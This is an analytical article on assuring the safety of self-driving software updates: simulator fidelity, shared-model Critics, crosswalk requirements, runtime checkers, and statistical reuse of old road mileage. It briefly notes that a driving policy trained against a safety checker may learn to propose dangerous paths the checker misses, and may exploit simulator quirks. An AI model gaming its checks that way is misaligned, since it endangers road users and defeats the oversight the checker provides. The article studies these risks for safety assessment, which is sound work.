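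For a single fix, the developer can first check that the simulation reproduces the fault. *X-World 1.6* describes using its simulator to examine whether the target failure occurs again. Suppose the old software brakes too late in 70 of 100 simulated repeats of the cut-in, and the update does so in 5. That is some evidence that the fix works. If the old software also brakes too late in only 5, the simulator has probably lost whatever made the real scene difficult, and the update's good result is not evidence that the fix works.

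### The same foundation model in all three roles

Even a realistic simulation needs a way to evaluate the driving in it. At Waymo, a model called the Critic flags the original driving fault, supplies rewards when the policy trains in simulation, and checks that the fix works. The Critic, the simulator and the driving policy all derive from one foundation model, so an error in that model can affect every stage.

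Suppose the car that cuts across is towing a low, empty trailer, and the foundation model represents such trailers badly. The robotaxi pulls in behind the car and misses the trailer by 20 centimetres. The Critic measures several metres to the back of the car and does not flag the event. In training, it rewards the policy for moving smoothly into the space behind a towing car. When the next release candidate drives a simulated version of the scene, the trailer may be missing from the generated images, or the Critic may fail to detect it again. Engineers would then have favourable results from the road, training and simulation, all caused by the foundation model's poor representation of trailers.

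Shared errors can greatly increase the number of faults that pass every stage. If each of three stages misses 10% of faults independently, one fault in 1,000 passes all three. Suppose instead that each stage still misses 10%, but that 2% of faults involve something the foundation model can't represent, so all three stages miss them. About 2% of faults then get through, roughly 20 times as many. Improving each stage separately would barely reduce that figure unless it also fixed the shared weakness.

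Waymo's reply that a separate Critic keeps the policy from grading itself is partly convincing. The company adapts the Critic to a different task, so the policy's confidence in a manoeuvre doesn't determine the grade. Waymo also says that the foundation model produces explicit objects and road maps alongside its internal representations, which give the Critic signals it can verify. A program can then calculate exactly whether two vehicles overlapped, but the calculation will omit the trailer if the model never produced an explicit object for it.

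Building the Critic from a different model would not entirely remove the problem. Yan and colleagues' results for two separately trained image classifiers imply that when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about three times in four. Some of those images were probably hard for any classifier, but two models trained on the same recordings are still likely to make many of the same mistakes. An independent Critic would therefore need different training data as well as a different model.

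A similar problem arises when a developer trains and tests in the same simulator. Xiaomi trained a policy by reinforcement learning in its world model, with a penalty for collisions, and tested it on 1,000 other scenes in a simulator built on the same model. The collision rate was 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for the better of two existing policies. The policy can't simply have memorised the test scenes, because they were new, but it may have learned to exploit quirks of the simulator that real roads don't have.

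One way for developers to make the evidence more independent is to keep the real test events out of the Critic's training as well as the policy's. This helps only if someone other than the Critic decides what counts as a pass. Otherwise, the trailer will be missing from the test results too.

People can watch a random sample of the drives that the Critic passed. If one pass in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one false pass, and reviewing it takes about 150 hours at three minutes per drive. The reviewers should watch original camera footage where it exists, because a person can't spot a trailer that is missing from the simulation. Waymo says that it adds expert human judgement to its measurements, and Favarò and colleagues describe a safety-case team that is independent of the people who run the tests, with a further internal reviewer. This independence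 guards against wishful thinking, but these reviewers may still depend on results from the same models.

Some measurements rely less on the foundation model. A program can check whether the car's path came close to any solid lidar return, whatever the object was, and an accelerometer registers an impact even if no model detected anything. In the track tests, Waymo's staff know where they placed the mannequin. A second simulator can expose errors in the first. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a simulator that generates sensor data with one that reconstructs recorded scenes, keeping the driving policy and the rest of the test the same. If a candidate passes in one and fails in the other, at least one simulator is wrong about that scene.

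Road driving is the most independent check on a simulator because real roads include things the simulator may omit, such as a trailer. Test drivers can look for faults before release, and engineers can then compare the simulator's predictions with the first weeks of service. Suppose it predicted 20 minor collisions over a given distance and the cars had 31. If the prediction were right, a count of 31 or more would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so engineers would have good reason to distrust the simulator's next prediction. The comparison is much weaker for serious crashes, because if the simulator predicted half a crash, observing either zero or one would reveal little about its accuracy. Favarò and colleagues describe monitoring each rollout to see whether performance matches the prediction, but they publish no results from this monitoring.

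## Verifying requirements, and checking the policy while it drives

Two kinds of check can stay the same when the policy changes. Before release, engineers can test each new policy against the same written requirements. On the road, a separate program can check every path the policy proposes and reject the dangerous ones.

### A crosswalk rule as a test

Legislators write traffic law for people, who fill the gaps with common sense. The rule "yield to a pedestrian in a crosswalk" omits most of the details a test program needs, such as how near the kerb a person has to be and what the car should do if she steps out too late for it to stop. US states also word the rule differently, and some require a driver to yield only if the pedestrian is on the car's half of the road or close to it.

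Waymo's criterion for road rules begins with identifying and interpreting them so that engineers can turn them into testable requirements, according to Favarò and colleagues. The company has not published the requirements themselves. A requirement for the crosswalk might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A pedestrian is in a marked crosswalk, or within a metre of it and walking towards it, and the car can still stop in time by braking at 3 m/s² or less |
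| Required action | The car stays out of the crosswalk until the pedestrian has left its lane and the lane next to it |
| Tolerance | If the car stops, its front bumper is 1 to 5 metres short of the crosswalk |
| Exceptions | A police officer waves the car through, or the car is already in the crosswalk when the pedestrian arrives |
| Pass rate | At least 99.5% of test scenarios, and at most one failure per 10,000 encounters on the road |

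The requirement's trigger has to use the pedestrian's true position, which engineers know in a simulated or staged test. If it used the car's own detections, a car that didn't detect the pedestrian would never trigger the requirement and so could not fail it.

The braking limit in the trigger also leaves some situations uncovered. At 25 mph, a car that responds after half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop. If someone steps out 20 metres ahead, this requirement doesn't apply, although emergency braking at 7 m/s² would stop the car in about 15 metres. Engineers need a second requirement for situations where only harder braking would stop the car in time, and a third for when it can't stop in time.

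The law specifies no pass rate, and in a large fleet even a small failure rate produces frequent failures. *Tesla*, an article in the Austrian magazine trend, reports that Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week. If each ride met four pedestrians at crosswalks, one failure in 10,000 encounters would mean 200 failures a week. To show with 95% confidence that a candidate is no worse than that, engineers would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

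The two pass rates in the table measure different things, because engineers choose hard scenarios for testing and most real encounters are easy. Waymo uses both kinds. Favarò and colleagues describe minimum scores for fixed groups of scenarios, and target rates per mile or per encounter for the behaviours that the company prioritises. Waymo estimates those rates from road driving or simulated deployments, and its staff also review a sample of the events.

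### Coverage, and habits that nobody wrote down

Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests have exercised. Requirement coverage is 100% if every requirement has at least one test, even if each test takes place at noon on a dry road. A stricter list would combine conditions. Five kinds of pedestrian, five things that might hide them, four crosswalk layouts, four approach speeds, three light levels and three types of weather make 3,600 combinations. A well-chosen set of about 30 tests can include every pair of conditions, such as a wheelchair user at night, but it will miss many combinations of three, such as a wheelchair user at night behind a parked van.

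Waymo's subject-matter experts write its requirements and attach measurable checks to each. According to Favarò and colleagues, staff assess the risk from each requirement that a candidate release hasn't passed, and risks rated above "Very Low" go into a separate risk-management process. A verified release can therefore have known failures that the company has judged acceptable.

Behaviour that no requirement mentions is harder to control. Many drivers slow down beside a van that has stopped at a crosswalk, because someone may be walking in front of it. Nothing in the table requires this, but a policy that learned from human driving may do the same, and an update could remove the habit. If no test scenario hides a pedestrian in front of a van, the new version can pass every test that the old one passed and still overtake the van at full speed.

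Waymo looks for missing requirements by comparing the car's intended behaviour with its actual behaviour on the road or in simulation. This can reveal the missing rule about vans, but only after a car has overtaken one and someone has recognised that it shouldn't have.

### What formal verification can prove

Engineers can test only a sample of the possible situations. With formal verification, they try to prove that a network's output f(x) stays within specified limits for every input x in a given set.

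A network with two units shows why proving a limit on a network's output can take many cases. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take two such units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and let the network's output be h₁ + h₂. For x between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges puts the network's output between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives a tighter limit. If x is zero or positive, h₂ is zero and the output is at most 1, and if x is negative, h₁ is zero and the output is again at most 1. This proof needs two cases, and each further unit can double the number.

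In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Each network had 300 units with two possible states each, so a proof could require checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations in the worst case. The researchers' method avoided examining most of them. Verification tools have improved since then. At the sixth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, in 2025, tools had to prove or disprove properties of given networks within a time limit. A typical property for image networks is that small changes to the pixels of a given picture do not change the output.

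Engineers are much further from proving the crosswalk requirement. The aircraft networks had five inputs with physical meanings, such as distance and speed, so the researchers could write down exactly which situations the proof covered. A driving policy receives millions of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for all the images that show a pedestrian about to cross. Engineers might prove that a slight change in brightness can't make the network miss the pedestrian in one image, but that proof would not cover an image of the same pedestrian in a different coat.

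Yielding also takes several seconds, and each action the car takes changes what its cameras record next. A proof would have to include a model of the cameras, the brakes and everyone nearby, and would be only as reliable as that model. It would also apply to only one set of parameters, so the developer would have to repeat it after retraining, with no guarantee that the property still held. For now, proof is more practical for a small program that guards the policy.

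### The Simplex architecture

Engineers had this idea long before learned driving policies. Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, explained it in a 2001 article. A complex controller runs the machine because it performs better, and a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly is kept as a backup. A decision program switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the machine in a state the simple one couldn't recover from. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

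For a car approaching an occupied crosswalk, the simple controller might only brake. Let d be the distance to the crosswalk, v the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The car can still stop in time if

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

At 25 mph, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the right-hand side is about 18 metres. If the policy proposes holding the car's speed for another tenth of a second at 30 metres, the checker accepts, because the car will still have about 29 metres left. At 18.5 metres, the same proposal would leave about 17.4, so the checker rejects it and the simple controller brakes. Every accepted action leaves the car able to stop, and the same holds for each later decision, whatever the policy proposes, provided that the formula describes the real car and the distance is right.

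A checker for a whole ADS has to do more. The policy proposes a trajectory, which is a series of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. The checker can calculate whether the tyres could hold the road on each curve, whether the car would overlap the predicted position of anyone nearby, and whether it would enter a crosswalk or junction illegally. If the trajectory fails a check, the car needs another one immediately.

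Strict checking can cause needless interventions. A checker that examines ten trajectories a second and wrongly rejects one in a million would intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is about 1,100 times a day, and some of those interventions could be sudden braking in front of other traffic. Waymo has a separate release criterion for improper stops and slowing, which includes an estimate of how many collisions they contribute to, so its reviewers should notice a checker that is much too strict.

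### Waymo's onboard validation layer

In its August 2026 post on AI lessons, Waymo said its validation layer is independent and called it "non-negotiable" for expanding a driverless service safely. The layer checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo described it as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, but did not explain what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

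The layer has a similar purpose to Simplex, but Waymo called it "AI-based" and said that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. It is therefore not the small, fixed program that Sha had in mind. A program that checks traffic law probably needs some learned parts, because a short formula can determine whether a curve is too tight but not whether a police officer's wave overrides a red light. However, engineers can't analyse such a program as thoroughly as a braking formula, and it may need retraining too.

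The onboard layer's independence may also be limited. In the December 2025 post, Waymo said that the World Decoder, part of its foundation model, generates trajectories for the car and "signals for trajectory validation". If the onboard layer relies on these signals, the model that generates a trajectory also supplies some of the evidence for rejecting it. Waymo does not say how much the layer depends on them.

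### Does a stable checker let old evidence count?

A developer could argue that the miles driven before an update still count as evidence if the update changes the policy but not the checker. The checker stopped dangerous trajectories for 100 million miles under earlier policies, so, the developer would say, it will stop the new policy's dangerous trajectories too. This argument has four premises.

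It depends, first, on the checker being correct. The braking formula gives 18 metres on a dry road, but on packed snow the car might brake at only 2.5 m/s² and need about 27 metres. A checker still set to 4 m/s² would intervene about nine metres too late. Engineers can look for errors like this far more easily in a formula than in a learned checker.

The checker must also detect the hazard. If it gets its list of objects from the same perception network as the policy, and that network misses a pedestrian, the checker will approve a path that hits them. A direct check for lidar returns in the car's path would make the checker less dependent on that network.

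There also has to be a safe alternative. Braking is usually safe before a crosswalk, but a car that stops in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. Simplex deals with this by intervening while the simple controller can still recover. In traffic, recovery depends partly on what other drivers do, so nobody can calculate the last safe moment to intervene exactly.

Finally, the checker must be unchanged. The developer might retrain a learned checker, or loosen a threshold because the new policy triggers too many rejections. Retraining the perception network also changes the checker's inputs, even if the checker's code stays the same. If an update changes both an AI-based layer and the policy, the miles driven before the update give little direct support to either.

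Keeping the same checker when the policy is updated doesn't guarantee the same level of safety, unless the checker catches everything. Let uₖ be the number of dangerous trajectories of kind k that the policy proposes per million miles, and mₖ the share of them that the checker misses. The number that get through per million miles is Σ uₖmₖ. For example, suppose the checker misses 0.1% of trajectories that brake too late and 50% of those that cut in behind a low trailer. The old policy proposes nine of the first kind and one of the second per million miles, so about 0.5 get through. The new policy proposes two and four. It makes 40% fewer dangerous proposals, yet about 2.0 get through, nearly four times as many, because more of them are the kind the checker often misses.

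Training can make this worse. If the policy is trained with reinforcement learning in a simulator that includes the checker, and loses reward only when the checker rejects a trajectory, it may learn to propose dangerous trajectories that the checker misses.

Evidence from an old policy carries over to a new one for narrow properties. If a fixed program has reliably kept the car below a set speed, it will probably keep doing so under a new policy, provided that the program and the way it measures speed stay the same. For broader properties, the developer could run both policies on the same scenarios and compare the kinds of trajectory that the checker rejects. If these are similar, the checker's old record is more relevant to the new policy, although the comparison leaves out trajectories that the checker should have rejected but didn't.

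Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that a Waymo robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end AI would be "a completely different vehicle", and that it would be a "really suspect claim" to say the existing safety data carried over. He was discussing a possible change of architecture, so his remark doesn't establish how much evidence still applies after an ordinary retraining.

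### The dispute over end-to-end systems

"End-to-end" has two meanings, which people often confuse. In end-to-end training, errors in the final driving decision adjust every part of the network. Waymo trains its model this way. A "pure" end-to-end design takes in raw sensor data and outputs driving commands without an intermediate stage that engineers can inspect.

Waymo objects to the pure design. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in August 2026 that such systems "are not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate", according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that hallucinations in a car have real consequences. Waymo gave no test results for the systems it had tried. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favour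 Waymo, given its head start.

Waymo's design makes it easier to trace faults in an update. If a new version drives through an occupied crosswalk, engineers can check whether the pedestrian was on the model's list of objects. If she wasn't, perception probably failed; otherwise the fault is probably in prediction or planning. In a pure end-to-end system, they would have to work this out indirectly. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible".

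Wayve, a London company that licenses its end-to-end driving software to carmakers, responds by criticizing pre-programmed safety logic. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, argues that such logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Wayve's system produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Badrinarayanan's objection is fair against a long list of hand-written rules, but much weaker against a physical limit such as stopping distance, which also applies in unfamiliar situations.

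Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in an interview in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers can't just add data and "hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that is safe by design and supports a safety case. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, and it appeals to carmakers partly because its system doesn't need the mapping and local coding that slow expansion. Nissan calls the system the "most advanced", but its technology chief told Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Nissan is both an investor in Wayve and a customer, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

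Tesla defends learned driving software by arguing that good driving is hard to write down as rules. Elluswamy said that the company's older modular software was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. For example, a programmer would have to choose a number for how long a car should hold up traffic to give a hesitant pedestrian more room, while a network can learn an answer from thousands of drivers. Tesla also has a strong commercial interest in learned software making up for the lack of lidar, because it sells cars with cameras as their main sensors. In October 2026, Elon Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and promoted a Tesla update for detecting animals at night, as Price (2026) reported in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’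 as robotaxi rivals clash*. His claim about detection doesn't answer the objection to pure end-to-end designs.

The most direct reply to Waymo's post came from Pierre Ferragu, an analyst at New Street Research, which rates Tesla shares a "Buy". "Either you accept statistics as proof of safety, or you don't," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock’s 3-Week Rally Faces A Test*. He accused Waymo of relying on statistics from 200 million miles while warning that statistics can't establish trust in a black box. These positions are consistent, because a new version of the software has no crash record of its own yet. But Ferragu's point counts against Waymo if it treats its mileage as proof that each new release is safe.

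Waabi, which also sells self-driving technology, claims to avoid the choice. It describes its end-to-end trained system as "fully interpretable" and says the vehicle makes minimal-risk manoeuvres if a fault occurs. Tracing a decision would help engineers diagnose a failure, but it wouldn't stop the vehicle from acting on a bad one unless something also checked the decision in time.

Mobileye, a supplier that competes with these companies, argues that end-to-end systems might run for a few hours between failures, orders of magnitude short of what driverless cars need. Its *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving* cites a live demonstration by Musk with roughly one hour between failures. This is very thin evidence, because one failure in an hour is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 11 minutes to 40 hours, and the result applies only to the version he was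 driving.

Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he "wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other". His university has worked with Wayve on a framework for testing driving datasets (University of Warwick, *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework*, 2025). Even so, the public evidence supports his caution, since none of these companies has offered a controlled comparison of the two designs.

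The designs may also be closer than the arguments suggest. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and suspects that both camps exaggerate their differences, partly to impress investors. Waymo's model is harder to inspect than its list of objects implies, because its components also pass each other learned embeddings, which are long strings of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader. After an update, engineers could find every pedestrian correctly listed and still not know what had changed in the other information the planner uses.

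## How much road evidence carries over to a new version

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to the Safety Impact hub, a web page where the company publishes its crash statistics. A release candidate has driven none of those miles. This matters mainly because a new version can't quickly build up its own safety record for the worst crashes.

### The rule of three

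If crashes of some kind occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). It falls to 5% when λn equals ln 20, or about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without such a crash, any true rate above 3/n would have made that result less than 5% likely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

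The best-known application of this reasoning to self-driving cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. US roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

Americans now drive around 80 million miles for every traffic death, or 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and uses a software version for ten weeks, that version covers 40 million miles. If nobody dies, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is 7.5 per 100 million miles, six times the human rate. A version as deadly as human drivers would have a 61% chance of no deaths over that distance,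 and one three times as deadly would have a 22% chance.

Lowering the bound to the human rate would take 240 million miles, or 60 weeks, with no deaths. A version with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. One death would raise the required distance to about 380 million miles, and two would raise it to about 500 million. A fleet ten times as large could drive 240 million miles in six weeks. At the current fleet size, no regularly updated version will be in service long enough for deaths alone to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate.

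### Waymo's crash record

Waymo (2026) reported that its cars were in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been in the same areas, based on more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. The figure through June was 95%.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and uses police reports to identify the serious ones. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Human crash rates vary widely from place to place, so Waymo weights the benchmark towards the places where its cars drive most. The benchmark is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

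The comparison includes crashes that other people caused. In September 2025, for example, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then struck the rider, who died, according to the incident report described in the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*.

Waymo reports its results as percentages and numbers of crashes avoided. The approximate counts in this table are calculated from those figures, including those in an earlier edition of Waymo's hub.

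| Data up to | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The reduction grew because Waymo added about 100 million miles without adding a serious crash. Three crashes is still a small number, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. The latest count may also be incomplete, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown until it obtains the police report.

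### Independent checks and criticisms

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

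IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The agreement is good evidence that Waymo's result doesn't depend on its choice of method. But IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and the reduction in all police-reportable crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The researchers compared Waymo with whole urban areas and did not weight the human rate towards the streets Waymo's cars used, which may explain part of the weaker result in San Francisco. Their data end in December 2024, so they don't cover later software.

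Several researchers who spoke to Zipper in January 2026, before the IIHS study came out, were unconvinced by Waymo's figures. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the subject. He also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on slow urban streets. The benchmark leaves out freeways, which partly answers this objection but also means the record does not show how safe the cars are there.

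Koopman objected that robotaxis often have nobody inside to injure. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. He assumed that a robotaxi carries one passenger half the time and is otherwise empty, while a human-driven taxi always has a driver and carries a passenger half the time. The robotaxi would then injure only a third as many occupants even if it crashed just as often. Waymo replies that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes with airbag deployment were 82% below the benchmark, the same reduction as for injury crashes. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% lower, which empty seats can't explain. Empty cars may explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

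Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had then driven by its two fatal crashes, and found a higher death rate than the national average. But with only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, and Raifman agreed that Waymo hadn't driven enough for a clear conclusion. If there have been no fatal crashes since, as the table suggests, the same calculation now gives 0.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the average. The comparison is also biased against Waymo, because it divides deaths in crashes between Waymo cars and human-driven ones by Waymo's miles alone, while the national rate divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

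Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, has argued that a company can't claim its cars are safe without describing how its staff assist them remotely. The crash record reflects the cars and the staff together. If Waymo halved its remote staff, its old record would be weaker evidence about the new service, even with the same software.

### What a pooled record can hide

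Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them by version would make the statistics less reliable. It points out that researchers also pool data from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far. Waymo describes the hub as a retrospective check and says it uses its safety framework to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

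Pooling crash records across software versions can hide a bad version. If the last 40 million miles had been driven by a version with five times Waymo's usual rate of serious crashes, it would have had about two such crashes. That would raise the total from three to five, compared with 58 expected of human drivers, and the hub would still show a reduction of about 91%.

Human drivers would have about eight serious crashes in the 40 million miles that a version drives in ten weeks, so a version that had none would almost certainly be better than they are. But Waymo's usual rate is only about one per 90 million miles, so ten weeks without a serious crash can't on their own show that the new version is as good as the old one.

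Less serious crashes are more informative because there are more of them. At Waymo's usual rate, 40 million miles would produce about 27 crashes with any injury, so a doubling would be obvious. But nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and the IIHS findings suggest that in most of those another driver ran into the Waymo car. Only seven of the injury crashes involved pedestrians, or about one per 40 million miles. If an update doubled the danger to pedestrians, the fleet would have about one extra pedestrian crash in ten weeks, too few to distinguish from chance.

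Outsiders can roughly gauge how recent software performs by subtracting one edition of Waymo's figures from the next. The June edition added 100 million miles and about 61 injury crashes to the December totals, or 0.6 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.7 before. The versions in service during that half-year seem to have been no worse overall than earlier ones. But the comparison mixes software versions, and also cities, because the June edition added Atlanta.

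### Three ways to count the old miles

A developer could treat all versions as one system and count every mile driven by earlier versions in full. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a simple, unchanged safety checker might justify this, but only as "a first approximation", because retraining changes the errors the checker has to catch.

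Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. He warned that bad software could turn a car into a "death machine" from one week to the next. Resetting avoids crediting a new version with miles driven by earlier ones. But an update that fixes a deadly fault would also start with no road evidence, which could give companies a reason to postpone large fixes.

Someone would also have to decide which updates are major, and the amount of changed code or retraining is a poor guide. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one planner failed more previously passed tests after they trained small added layers than after they retrained the whole network.

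The developer could instead give each old mile a weight w between 0 and 1, with a lower weight for a larger change. If earlier versions drove n₀ miles and the new version has driven n₁, the effective mileage is n₁ + wn₀. For example, if earlier versions drove 200 million miles without a certain type of crash and the new one has driven 10 million, the effective mileage is 10 + 200w million.

| Weight of old miles | Effective miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
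|---|---|---|
| 1 (one system) | 210 million | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 110 million | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 30 million | 10 |
| 0 (start again) | 10 million | 30 |

The upper bound depends far more on the weight given to the old version's record than on the new version's own record, and there is no established way to derive that weight from the change. The weight could reasonably differ between types of failure. After a retraining, for example, the old record probably still applies to tyre failures but may not apply to yielding to cyclists.

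Waymo's approach is closest to discounting. Favarò and colleagues explain that the company can rely more or less on data from earlier releases depending on the scope of the changes, and that the type of data affects how confident it is in its predictions. They do not publish any weights.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is a more systematic way to combine old and new evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing her beliefs about the failure rate before the new miles, and updates it with the results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when there are almost no failures, the details they made up to complete the prior can determine the answer.

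Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other researchers have developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the least favourable result that any prior consistent with them would give. Earlier versions dealt with systems such as nuclear protection, where testers expect no failures. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cars, where crashes do occasionally happen.

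Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate and ε a lower rate that the engineers aimed for. Before the new version drives on public roads, the assessor has confidence θ that its rate is no higher than ε. In the worst case, a version that met the target has a rate of exactly ε, and one that missed it has a rate just above p, where it is hardest to detect. After n miles without a failure, her confidence that the rate is no higher than p is therefore at least about

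θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate of 1.25 per 100 million miles. After 40 million miles without a death, her confidence that the cars are no more dangerous than human drivers rises to 93%. It would reach 95% after about 66 million miles, compared with 240 million under the rule of three. This Bayesian 95% is the probability that the cars are safe enough, given her prior belief, whereas the 95% in the rule of three means that cars more dangerous than human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. If her prior confidence were only 50%, she would need about 260 million miles, so most of the reduction in miles comes from the prior belief.

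If one death occurred in the 40 million miles, the method would also need a lower limit on the death rate, because even perfect software can't prevent every fatal crash. With a limit of one death per 8 billion miles, the guaranteed confidence would fall from 93% to about 11%. In the worst case, a version that met the target would almost never have a fatal crash, so the death would suggest that this version missed it.

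When the new version is an update, part of θ can come from the old version. If the assessor is 97% confident that the old version met the target, and 93% confident that the new one is no worse, she can be at least 90% confident that the new one meets it too, because her doubts of 3% and 7% add up to 10%. Miles driven by the old version can't support the 93%, which has to come from regression tests and simulation. If the target concerns deaths, even the 97% would be hard to justify from a short period of service.

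The assessor also can't simply reuse her beliefs about the old version as the prior for the new one. In a 2020 paper, Bev Littlewood, Kizito Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed that this can make her overconfident even if she is certain that the new version is better. Suppose she thought there was a 90% chance that the old version would never cause a death and a 10% chance that it was ten times as deadly as human drivers. If she applied the same odds to the new version, 40 million miles without a death would make her 99.9% confident in it. But the update might have improved a very dangerous version into one only slightly worse than human drivers. Such a version would be much harder to detect, so her confidence should be only about 94%.

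### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Miles driven by earlier versions can also be evidence for the process that approved each release. If a developer predicted the crash rate of every past version before release, and the road results matched, its prediction for the next one deserves more trust. Waymo makes a general form of this argument when it says that its road results build confidence in its safety framework.

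The number of releases matters more than the number of miles for estimating how often a new release will perform worse than predicted. If 12 releases in a row performed as predicted, the exact form of the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 22% of releases from the same process would perform worse than predicted. Lowering that limit to below 5% would take about 60 successful releases in a row. Waymo doesn't state on its hub how many releases its 271 million miles cover.

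The argument also assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones. Twelve accurate predictions for small corrections on city streets would only weakly support a prediction for the first release built on a new foundation model. Developers also tend to release versions with good predicted results, and some of those results will have looked good by luck. The released versions will therefore do somewhat worse on the road than predicted, even if the simulator is accurate on average.

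A trend of improvement is weaker evidence than a series of tested predictions, because a trend averages over many updates and the next one could still make the car worse. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, recorded while the company kept updating its software. In their 2020 paper, they concluded that forecasts from such models are useful for planning but should not be the direct basis for safety decisions.

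No developer seems to have published a comparison of predicted and observed crash rates for each release. Waymo's hub gives only observed outcomes and doesn't separate them by software version. Other robotaxi companies do not publish enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate crash rates, according to IIHS.

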